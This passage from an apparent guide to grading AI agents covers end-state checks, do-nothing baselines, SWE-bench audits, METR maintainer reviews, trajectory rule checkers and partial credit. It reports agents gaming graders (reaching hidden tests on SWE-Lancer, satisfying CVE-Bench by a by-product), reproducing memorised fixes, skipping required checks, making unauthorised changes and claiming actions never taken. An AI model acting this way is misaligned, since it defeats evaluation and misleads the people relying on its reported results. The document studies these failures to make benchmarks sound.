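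Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change. About three quarters of these violations came from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two such emails. In these tasks the agent should ask before doing anything, so any change is a violation. The tasks also have no goal state, so every run counts as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks the rate was 4.1%, which is the better estimate of what a goal-only check would miss.

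The two methods give different results when the agent later undoes a change. If the shop agent had noticed its mistake and removed the Tea Tray's flag, a full comparison of end states would pass the episode, but checking each change against a list of authorised changes would still find two that weren't on it. Passing the episode seems fairer if a flag was wrong for a few seconds, but failing it seems fairer if the mistake was a message to a customer.

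Full comparison has its own false negatives. An agent that added the harmless note "January best seller" to each product would fail, even if the owner would have welcomed it. The builder has to decide in advance which extra changes are acceptable, and tell the agent which ones if that isn't obvious.

### When doing nothing passes

Sometimes the correct end state is the same as the initial state. For example, if a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable flight, the agent should look up the ticket, find the rule and refuse. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passes it too.

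Zhu and colleagues ran τ-bench on an agent that returned immediately without acting. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the same airline tasks.

They describe this as overestimating performance by 38%. That is accurate for the do-nothing agent, whose true score is zero, but it probably overstates the error for a real agent. An agent that finds the rule and explains it deserves to pass, so only the impossible tasks it passed by accident inflate its score. The database alone can't identify those tasks.

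One remedy is to require the agent to give its reason for refusing in a form a script can read, as ServiceNow did with the status codes in its revision of WebArena. Another is to pair each impossible task with a possible one that looks almost the same, such as cancelling a refundable ticket. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so the do-nothing agent would fail every pair.

SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, has a milder form of the problem. On ambiguous tasks, it checks only that the agent changed nothing, not whether it asked a question. An agent that never acts therefore gets a clean result on all 45 of these tasks, which make up 22% of the benchmark. A do-nothing agent takes very little time to run, and any leaderboard should list its score alongside the others.

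### What the checklist study found in ten benchmarks

The do-nothing agent was one experiment in a broader study. Zhu and colleagues began with 17 agentic benchmarks that major AI companies had used or that had won academic awards. From their own experience, published advice and known faults, they compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has items on the design of tasks, the grading of outcomes and the reporting of results. They then applied it to ten of the benchmarks whose code was public, giving one point for each item that a benchmark satisfied:

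- SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD and MLE-bench, for programming and data work
- Cybench, for cybersecurity
- GAIA, for general assistance
- τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, for acting in a simulated environment

Of the ten, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all had gaps in their reporting. The points don't measure how much any flaw matters, so the team ran experiments on several of them.

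| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Some tasks require no change and no particular answer | A do-nothing agent scores 38% (airline) and 6% (retail) |
| τ-bench | A reply that lists all the data satisfies the substring check | Such an agent scores 40% and 9.6% |
| WebArena | Substring checks ignore extra text, and the judge accepts an empty reply where the reference is "N/A" | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
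| KernelBench | The random test inputs are too much alike | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld | Websites have changed since the builders wrote the checks | 13 of 46 Chrome tasks broken, and one agent's score in that part 28 points too low |

Only part of the score in the second row comes from listing answers, because the agent that lists everything also passes the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. Listing itself adds only 2 points on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the retail ones. In τ-bench's airline tasks, at least, accepting an unchanged database was by far the bigger fault.

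OSWorld has the opposite error, in which the grader fails correct work. Its Chrome tasks use live websites, and the grader finds the relevant part of a page by its position or label in the page's code, so it looks in the wrong place when a site changes its layout. The 28 points equal the entire share of broken tasks (13/46), which implies that the agent had done all 13 correctly. Saved copies of the websites would have prevented the problem, but they would have made the tasks slightly less realistic each year.

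KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors. It runs each kernel and a reference program on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. The inputs' values varied, but their shape and memory layout did not, so a kernel that failed on other shapes or layouts could pass. For some tasks, the correct output was the same whatever the input values. One such task is to compute the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. That mean is always 1/n, so a program that ignored its input and returned 1/n would pass.

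To estimate the effect, the team sampled three kernels for each of the easiest tasks and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write tests that would expose them. The team checked the tests by hand, then ran them on a large set of kernels from an earlier project by Lange and colleagues. The share of kernels counted as correct fell by about 31 percentage points. The drop could be larger or smaller for another agent's kernels.

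The evidence on WebArena is less consistent. The study criticizes the benchmark in its main text for using a judge model without validating it, but in its appendix it awards the point for validation, citing manual checks reported by Zhou and colleagues. The judge did make mistakes. For example, one question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes plus 8.

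The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. One of its graders searched the database's log for a command that makes the database pause. The log could contain that command even if the database hadn't executed it, and this flaw raised scores by 32.5%. In another test, the agent was supposed to make the web application contact a particular server. The grader checked only whether anyone had contacted the server, so the agent could pass by contacting it directly. The team discovered this because agents passed the check suspiciously often, and success rates fell by 10% after the repair.

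Overall, the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 points. In both cases, the grader checked for a by-product of success that could also appear when the task had not been done. Before testing agents, a builder who uses such an indirect sign should try to produce it without doing the task.

### Tests as ground truth for code

When an agent writes code, the grader runs tests on the files it leaves behind instead of comparing them with a reference, because two correct programs may have few lines in common. Each test calls the program with some input and checks the result.

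Suppose the shop's owner had asked for a program that finds the three best sellers in any month. A test that tries only January is too weak, since it also passes a program that always prints "Desk Lamp, Wall Clock, Tea Set". A test that calls a function named `rank_products` is too narrow if the request never mentioned that name, because it fails every correct program that uses a different name. The first test produces false positives and the second produces false negatives, and a single set of tests can produce both.

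The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, where users report problems as "issues" and developers propose changes as "pull requests". The agent receives an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two groups of tests:

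- Tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue.
- Regression tests, which pass before the fix and should still pass after it.

The second group of tests checks that the patch didn't break what already worked, much like checking that the Tea Tray stayed as it was. The agent sees neither group, and its patch has to pass every test. In 2024 OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

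Hiding the tests is necessary but not sufficient, because an agent that can still reach the tests that grade it can make them pass without doing the work. Zhu and colleagues scored 100% on SWE-Lancer this way.

Weak tests remained after the 2024 review. Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a plotting library that couldn't fit a curve to data with missing values. The project's test used data in which x and y were missing from the same rows. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removed the missing values from x and y separately and stopped with an error if the two ended up with different lengths. The patch passed, although a single row with an x and no y would trigger the error.

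One analysis found that agents passed without a correct patch on about 5% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. These false passes changed the average score by only around 2%, but they put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order. When leading agents are a point or two apart, a small error can change their ranking.

### Would the project accept the patch?

Better tests can catch more wrong patches, but no test suite covers everything a software project needs from a contribution. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared tests with human review.

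METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) describes an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none ready to merge.

| Problem found by the reviewers | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
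|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row concerns what tests normally measure, and the tests did fairly well there, missing one faulty patch out of four. The other problems were about as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed, so the test result gave almost no information about them. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time it took to do the whole job. These figures are rough, because there were only four such patches and METR's staff made the estimates rather than the projects' developers. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

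In March 2026 METR published a larger study with better reviewers. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what code goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, a maintainer said whether to merge it or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

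Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 34/68, or 50%. On that scale, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

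Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted figure is fairer, since the raw one counts rejections that human patches would also have received. But the adjustment is valid only if the maintainers' inconsistency affects agent and human patches equally, and nobody has checked that.

The maintainers knew that the patches had passed automated tests, and METR told them to ignore missing tests in the patches, both of which favoured the agents. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could close much of it.

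The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. A patch that works but has poor style is a true positive if a score of 60% means "fixes the reported behaviour in 60% of cases", but a false positive if it means "can do 60% of a developer's issues". Patches that didn't solve the problem are false positives under either reading, and the maintainers flagged more of them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for its predecessor, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the higher test score.

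METR also found that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That result is shaky, because the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant if the sample includes only the models that were the best at their release.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

METR looked mainly for patches that wrongly passed, whereas OpenAI looked for correct patches that failed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

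The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular implementation.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the task never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

In one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the issue asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer happened to create. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In another task, from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

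The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI selected because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could honestly score above 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. Further gains would have been hard to distinguish from luck or prior knowledge of the tests.

OpenAI's second reason was that models had prior knowledge of the tasks. The projects are public, so their code and fixes end up in companies' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, trying different prompts over up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced original fixes or descriptions for some tasks, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description,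 and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it.

Narrow tests and memorised solutions make each other worse, because a test that requires a name not given in the task fails a model that solves the problem from scratch and passes one that has memorised the original fix. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which supplied the agent runs for METR's second study, is now labelled "Flawed".

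OpenAI's finding is compatible with METR's, because the two measured different things. METR showed maintainers a sample of patches that had failed the tests, and found only 1 issue out of 27 on which a maintainer would have merged one. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, which is a much easier condition to meet. METR's sample is also small enough that the true rate could be as high as 19%, with 95% confidence.

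### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are longer and more realistic, and come from the history of software projects in much the same way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the automatic analysis. The first review judged 200 tasks broken and the second 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew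 its recommendation.

The headline figures of the two audits have different denominators, which makes SWE-Bench Pro look better than it is.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automatic filter flagged them |
| Judged broken | 82 | 200 or 249 |
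| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Neither audit examined the rest of its benchmark in the same depth, so both shares in the last row could be too low. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, independently estimates from a review of the whole set that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. That range excludes overly weak tests, which may explain part of the difference.

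OpenAI's two reviews also differed most on weak tests. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Weak tests are harder to find than tests that wrongly reject a patch, because when a test wrongly accepts a patch, the log shows no failure to investigate.

Agents sometimes pass broken tasks. The leading model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but the engineers considered only 482 sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 by the other review's count. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. In other cases, models may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

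Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without labeling which tasks are broken, so nobody else can recompute a model's score on the sound ones. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would probably be the most useful, since two models with the same total could score very differently on the sound tasks.

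## Comparing the recorded actions with a reference sequence or with rules

An end state shows what an agent changed, but not how it decided what to change. If the shop agent had skipped the sales report and guessed the three best sellers correctly, the shop would look the same as after a careful run. The execution log would show that the agent skipped the report, which the owner would want to know because the next guess could be wrong.

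Some actions are forbidden whatever the result, such as opening another customer's records, and some checks are compulsory, such as confirming the customer's identity before paying a refund. Cost also matters, since an agent that makes 300 calls for a job that needs eight is expensive to run even if it succeeds.

Graders often report an agent's resource use without letting it affect the verdict. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, lists tool calls, model calls, tokens and time. The kit always reports these figures and rejects any pass mark set for them. By contrast, a sample refund grader from Anthropic includes a limit of ten turns. A hard limit makes sense when a customer is waiting, but in other cases it marks slow, successful runs as failures.

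### Matching calls with a reference sequence

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines the usual measures. The table applies them to the shop log, first comparing only tool names, then both names and arguments. This comparison assumes the log keeps the agent's calls separate from any the grader made.

| Measure | Definition | Names only | Names and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reference calls in the same order and nothing else | Fail | Fail |
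| In-order match | All the reference calls in the same order, with extra calls allowed | Pass | Fail |
| Any-order match | All the reference calls in any order, with extra calls allowed | Pass | Fail |
| Precision | Share of the agent's calls that match a reference call | 7/8 | 6/8 |
| Recall | Share of the reference calls that the agent made | 7/7 | 6/7 |

Judged by name alone, the agent made every call in the reference plus a fourth `flag` call. When the arguments must match too, the call that flags the Tea Tray and the chart call with its two wrong numbers match nothing in the reference. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the shop log, F1 is 0.93 by name and 0.80 by name and arguments.

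In these figures, each reference call can match only once. Google Cloud's definition of precision is looser, since it counts how many of the agent's actions "also appear" in the reference. Applied literally to names, it would count all four `flag` calls and give 8/8, so the extra call would not lower the score. It's worth checking which rule a library uses.

None of the measures distinguishes a harmful extra call from a harmless one. If the chart had been right and the Tea Tray had been the only mistake, precision would have been 7/8 and recall 7/7, the same as for an agent that did everything correctly but opened the report twice. In-order and any-order matching would have passed both agents.

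In-order matching and exact matching both fail 23 of the shop task's 24 correct sequences because they accept only one order of the calls. Any-order matching passes all 24, but it also passes an agent that flags three products before opening the report. A better reference would fix the order of the first three calls and allow the other four in any order.

ADK recommends exact matching when any deviation should count as a failure, in-order matching when key calls must happen in a certain order, and any-order matching for cases such as five searches on one subject. Exact matching, the strictest of the three, is the default.

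Sometimes the same calls have different results in a different order. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The customer has a basic-economy ticket, and the airline doesn't allow flight changes on those. The reference sequence upgrades the ticket and then changes the flights. One agent tried to change the flights first, and a program enforcing the policy blocked the change. Any-order matching would treat the two sequences as equal.

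An end-state check can miss the same kind of error. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, changing an order's items locks the order, so the agent has to update the address first. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports three address updates that came too late and still earned full reward. The benchmark's software allowed them, and the final database matched the reference.

### Comparing arguments

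Like final answers, arguments are hard to compare because the same value can be written in several correct ways. The shop agent could set the dates to "January" or to the first and last day of the month. Function-calling benchmarks, which test whether a model can turn a request into the right call, therefore parse the call before comparing it. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard converts the model's output into a syntax tree and checks the function's name, the required parameters and their types. It then compares each value with a list of acceptable ones, so "NYC" and "New York" can both pass.

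A grader can also score parameter names separately from name-value pairs. Google Cloud's *Method* reference page lists a metric for each. If `draw_chart` takes one parameter per product, the shop agent has all three names right but only one of the three pairs. The scores show that the agent knew how to use the tool but entered two wrong numbers.

Many calls only look something up, and agents can reasonably differ in what they look up. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares only the calls that change data, by tool name and normalised arguments. An episode counts as wrongful if it contains a change that isn't in the reference. Under this rule, the shop agent could open any report without penalty, but flagging the Tea Tray would make the episode wrongful.

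### Mind2Web and the single recorded route

Mind2Web, which Deng and colleagues published in 2023, accepts only one route through each task. It contains over 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, each with the actions that a person took to complete it. At each step, the agent sees a saved page from that person's route and predicts the next action. A step is correct only if the agent picks the right element on the page and the right operation, including any text to type. A task is correct only if every step in it is correct.

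If the person reached the shop's sales report through a menu and the agent chose the search box, Mind2Web would mark the agent's step wrong, although both lead to the same page. The agent also couldn't continue its own way, because the next saved page comes from the person's route.

Small differences from the reference sequence can greatly lower the whole-task score. If an agent makes no mistakes but chooses an equally good alternative at 5% of steps, independently each time, a seven-step task is marked correct with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. In return, the tests are cheap to run, repeatable, and don't depend on live websites.

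### Rules that need no reference path

A rule checker doesn't compare the log with a model solution. It goes through the calls and looks for violations of conditions that should hold on any acceptable route. The shop task might have four:

- Every value in a call comes from the task or from the result of an earlier call.
- The agent reads January's sales before it flags anything.
- Every product that it flags is among the three best sellers.
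- Every bar in the chart equals that product's sales.

All 24 correct sequences satisfy these rules, and so does an agent that adds up the orders itself. The shop agent breaks the third rule with the Tea Tray and the fourth with its two swapped bars. It doesn't break the first, because the Tea Tray and the numbers 9 and 11 all appear in the sales report, although the numbers belong to other products. Checking that a value came from an earlier result catches invented values, but a separate rule has to check that the agent used the value in the right place.

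Rules can also come from the agent's own instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract these rules. For τ²-bench's airline agent, it found 68 rules about responses and 36 about the order of steps. It also lists forbidden pairs of calls and checks whether the calls' arguments come from the conversation.

Extracting rules automatically can cause one mistake to be counted twice. The airline's instructions forbid writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. A model may classify this as both a response rule and a step rule, so an agent that breaks it once loses points under both. Similarly, an agent that invents one argument for a tool call can break an argument rule, depart from the expected plan and leave the final state wrong.

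*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses a much simpler check that compares whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one.

### The trajectory-judge experiment

Testing a rule checker requires episodes whose faults are already known. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct episodes from a simulated refund desk. A fixed script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case to a person, and then replies. The desk's software pays refunds even without an eligibility check, so only the grader can detect that the check is missing.

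The test set has 400 episodes: 100 correct ones and 50 with each of six faults. To plant a fault, Mohammadi made one edit to the script's calls and replayed them, so the tools' responses fit the edited version. The rule checker has eight rules:

1. Email addresses, order numbers, product codes and refund amounts must come from the request or an earlier successful call.
2. The agent must look up an order before checking its eligibility.
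3. A refund requires an eligibility check that the order passed.
4. The refund must equal the authorised amount.
5. The order must belong to the customer the agent verified.
6. The order must not already have a refund.
7. The agent must reply exactly once, as its last step.
8. The agent must either pay a refund or pass the case to a person.

Mohammadi compared this checker with four judges. Three used a model with 14 billion parameters (14B). Of these, one received only the request and the reply, one received every step, and one took a majority vote over three readings of every step. The fourth judge used a smaller model (8B) and received every step. The table shows the number of episodes that each grader flagged as faulty.

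| Episodes | Rules | 14B, reply only | 14B, all steps | 14B, vote of three | 8B, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy (50) | 0 | 17 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product (50) | 50 | 17 | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Paid a refund without the eligibility check (50) | 50 | 37 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount (50) | 50 | 38 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
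| Stopped before acting (50) | 50 | 50 | 48 | 45 | 50 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply (50) | 0 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 50 |
| No fault (100) | 0 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

The rules detected every fault of four types and none of the other two. No rule required the agent to read the policy or checked the text of the reply.

The first four types of fault leave the reply exactly as it was in the correct episode, so a judge given only the reply can't detect them. The 14B judge given only the reply still flagged between a third and three quarters of the episodes with these faults, but it flagged the correct episodes they came from just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the rate for correct episodes from the rate for faulty ones and calls the result paired discrimination. On these four types, it is zero for the reply-only judge and 1.00 for the same model when given every step.

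The 8B judge caught 99% of all faults, the best sensitivity in the experiment, but it did so by flagging 397 of the 400 episodes. The same subtraction gives it a paired discrimination of −0.01, compared with 0.60 for the rules and 0.83 for the 14B judge with all steps. Voting tripled the cost of the 14B judge without measurably improving it.

Another test in October showed that the judge's instructions mattered as well as what it was shown. When the 14B judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination on the first four faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Telling it to check each step didn't make it check the reply, however. It caught one invented promise, an apology voucher, in all 8 episodes that contained it, but caught the other three promises in only 1 of 42. In one case it accepted a claim to have cancelled a subscription, although the log showed no cancellation.

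Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule to catch the first fault in the table. The rule required the script's calls in the script's order, and it flagged all 50 of those faults and none of the 100 correct episodes. Mohammadi then let the 14B model handle 60 cases itself. The original rules and an outcome check passed 47 of these episodes, but the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47.

Most of the 27 had passed the case to a person more than once, and 17 had done so without checking eligibility. A looser version of the rule, which allowed extra calls, still flagged those 17. Some may be real faults, since the original checks miss two types of fault. But the written procedure requires the eligibility check before money moves, and passing a case to a person doesn't move any money. The rule looked perfect on the planted faults because the correct episodes all came from the script the rule was copied from.

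The agent's own faults also differed from the planted ones. The checks found faults in 13 of the 60 episodes, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same October runs. Planted faults give exact labels, but a builder still needs to test the grader on some real episodes.

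### Correct end states reached the wrong way

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, looked for agents that skip a necessary check in τ²-bench's airline tasks but still pass. For example, a customer says they booked a flight that morning and asks to cancel it, which the airline allows within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking date. The episode passes because the simulated customer is telling the truth and the database ends up correct, but a real customer might lie.

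Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the airline's written policy into code that checks whether a change is allowed.
2. For each change in the log, the grader runs the relevant code with the agent's arguments.
3. When the code looks something up, the grader searches the earlier part of the log for the same look-up, or for another that returned the same information.
4. If it finds none, the agent acted without the information it needed. If the end state is also correct, the episode is a near miss.

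They ran six models on 50 tasks, four times each. Near misses made up 8–17% of the episodes in which the agent changed something. GPT-5 had the highest rate, with 17 of 98 episodes. These figures are shares of episodes, not of state-changing calls as Im reports. The denominator includes failed episodes, so the share among passing episodes with a change would be higher.

One of the researchers labelled about 400 episodes by hand to test the search in step 3. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label, but only 35–41% of the episodes that GPT-5.1-Codex's code flagged were real near misses. The perfect result is somewhat uncertain because the labels included only about 28 near misses and the team used the same labels to choose the better program. Agents most often skipped checking the flight's status, and the team had added the tool for that check to the benchmark itself.

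Other studies of τ-bench and τ²-bench report much higher rates. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual changes rather than episodes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 judge every episode from three models and disqualified any success that failed one of six tests. Several tests concern what the agent told the customer, such as whether it described the policy correctly.

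| Study | What counts as a violation | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues | A missing look-up before a change, with a correct end state | Episodes with a change | 8–17% |
| *PolicyGuide* | A missing look-up before a change | Changes in passing episodes | 25.4% (airline), 47.6% (retail) |
| Cao and colleagues | Failing any of six tests of actions and messages | Passing episodes | 27–78% |
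| Sharma and colleagues | Breaking any extracted rule | Passing episodes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% (48 of 58) |

The differences come largely from what each study counts. Sharma and colleagues found 723 violations across all of Claude's episodes, and in 449 of them the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. In one passing episode, AgentPex also flagged the agent's remark that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense". These violations break the instructions but would matter little to most airlines. The same study found seven far more serious cases, in which o4-mini changed an account without confirming who the customer was, but a single violation rate gives both kinds the same weight.

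### Whether the path should affect the verdict

Anthropic argues against requiring particular calls in a particular order, which it considers "too rigid" because agents often find valid approaches that the benchmark's designers didn't expect. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. Mind2Web and Mohammadi's ninth rule also support this advice.

Cao and colleagues take the opposite view, that a violation should disqualify an episode whatever its result, because a company can't accept an agent that skips authorisation or invents a confirmation. When they applied this standard, the share of tasks that a model passed in all four attempts fell to between 2% and 24%. The reliability of these figures depends on how accurately GPT-5 judged each violation, although the researchers also analysed 131 of the cases by hand.

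The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic objects to fixed sequences, but its own sample refund grader requires a call to `verify_identity`. A rule that the agent must confirm the customer's identity before paying still lets it choose all its other steps. The disagreement about what the rules permit is harder to resolve.

*Soteria* (2026) describes an agent that had to cancel two airline reservations. One didn't qualify for cancellation, so the agent upgraded it to business class and then cancelled it. *Soteria* classifies the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, and criticises τ²-bench for giving full credit. But the benchmark gave full credit because the database matched the expected result, which suggests its builders had expected the upgrade. Anthropic describes the reverse case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a τ²-bench booking policy.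 The model failed the task as written, although Anthropic thinks its solution was better for the customer.

A rule can also be stricter than its author intended. *NOMOS* (2026) replays its rules on episodes that passed without them and counts the calls they would have blocked. One airline rule, which requires the customer's confirmation before a booking, would have blocked 5 of the 6 booking calls in passing episodes. Someone would have to read the five logs to tell whether the agents skipped the confirmation or the rule misses some of the ways customers say yes.

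That replay takes little effort, and any builder should do it before letting a rule change a verdict. Until someone has read the flagged cases, it seems better to report violations next to the outcome score than to subtract them from it. After that, an episode should fail for breaking a rule only if the rule was in the agent's instructions and breaking it could do real harm. By that standard, an agent would fail for skipping an identity check but not for opening the sales report twice.

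## Giving partial credit

The shop agent got part of its task right, but under pass/fail scoring it gets the same "fail" as an agent that never opened the sales report. Partial credit replaces the verdict with a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the share of requirements the agent met.

To calculate a partial-credit score, a builder divides the task into parts, gives each part a weight and picks a formula for combining them. All three decisions affect the score, and changing only the formula can change which of two agents scores higher.

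### Dividing a task into checks

Benchmarks call the parts checkpoints, criteria or subgoals. The shop task divides naturally into four checks:

- The answer names the three best sellers (passed).
- Those three products are featured (passed).
- Nothing else in the shop has changed (failed).
- The chart is right (failed).

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) has 175 tasks set in a simulated software company. Each task is divided into checkpoints, which are worth points according to their importance. In one task, the agent earns points for copying a database program's code from a repository, for building the program and for starting it as a server. Short scripts check most of the work, and a model grades deliverables that a script can't. Someone who hadn't written the tasks reviewed the points to keep them consistent across tasks.

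*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) divides its tasks much more finely. Agents have to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. Each paper's rubric is a tree. The root is the requirement that the agent reproduce the paper's main contributions, the branches are the separate contributions, and the leaves are single requirements that pass or fail. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 leaves. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks.

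PaperBench weights each requirement by its importance relative to the others on the same branch, regardless of how hard it is to meet. Importance is a matter of opinion, even when experts judge it. A simple check is to recalculate every agent's score with equal weights. If the order of the agents changes, the ranking depends partly on the weights.

### Combining the parts

The simplest formula, used in *The Agent's First Day* (2026), takes the share of checkpoints the agent completed in each task and averages these shares over the tasks. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) uses a weighted version, dividing the weight of the checks that passed by the total weight.

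Other benchmarks multiply the scores from separate checks. τ-bench has two checks, and τ²-bench has five, which *SpeechGym* (2026) lists: the final database, the information in the agent's replies, the calls that change data, the state of the customer's device, and statements about the conversation, such as that the agent confirmed the refund. Each task uses only some of these. Since every check scores 0 or 1, the agent gets full credit if it passes all the checks a task uses and none otherwise.

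Xu and colleagues give a bonus for finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

An agent with 90% of the points scores 0.45, and the last 10% takes it to 1.

A fourth method, gate-then-average, treats some checks as critical. If any critical check fails, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the average of the remaining checks. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, combines scores this way at every level of a rubric tree.

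The table applies these formulas to the shop task with four equal checks. For gate-then-average, "nothing else changed" is the critical check.

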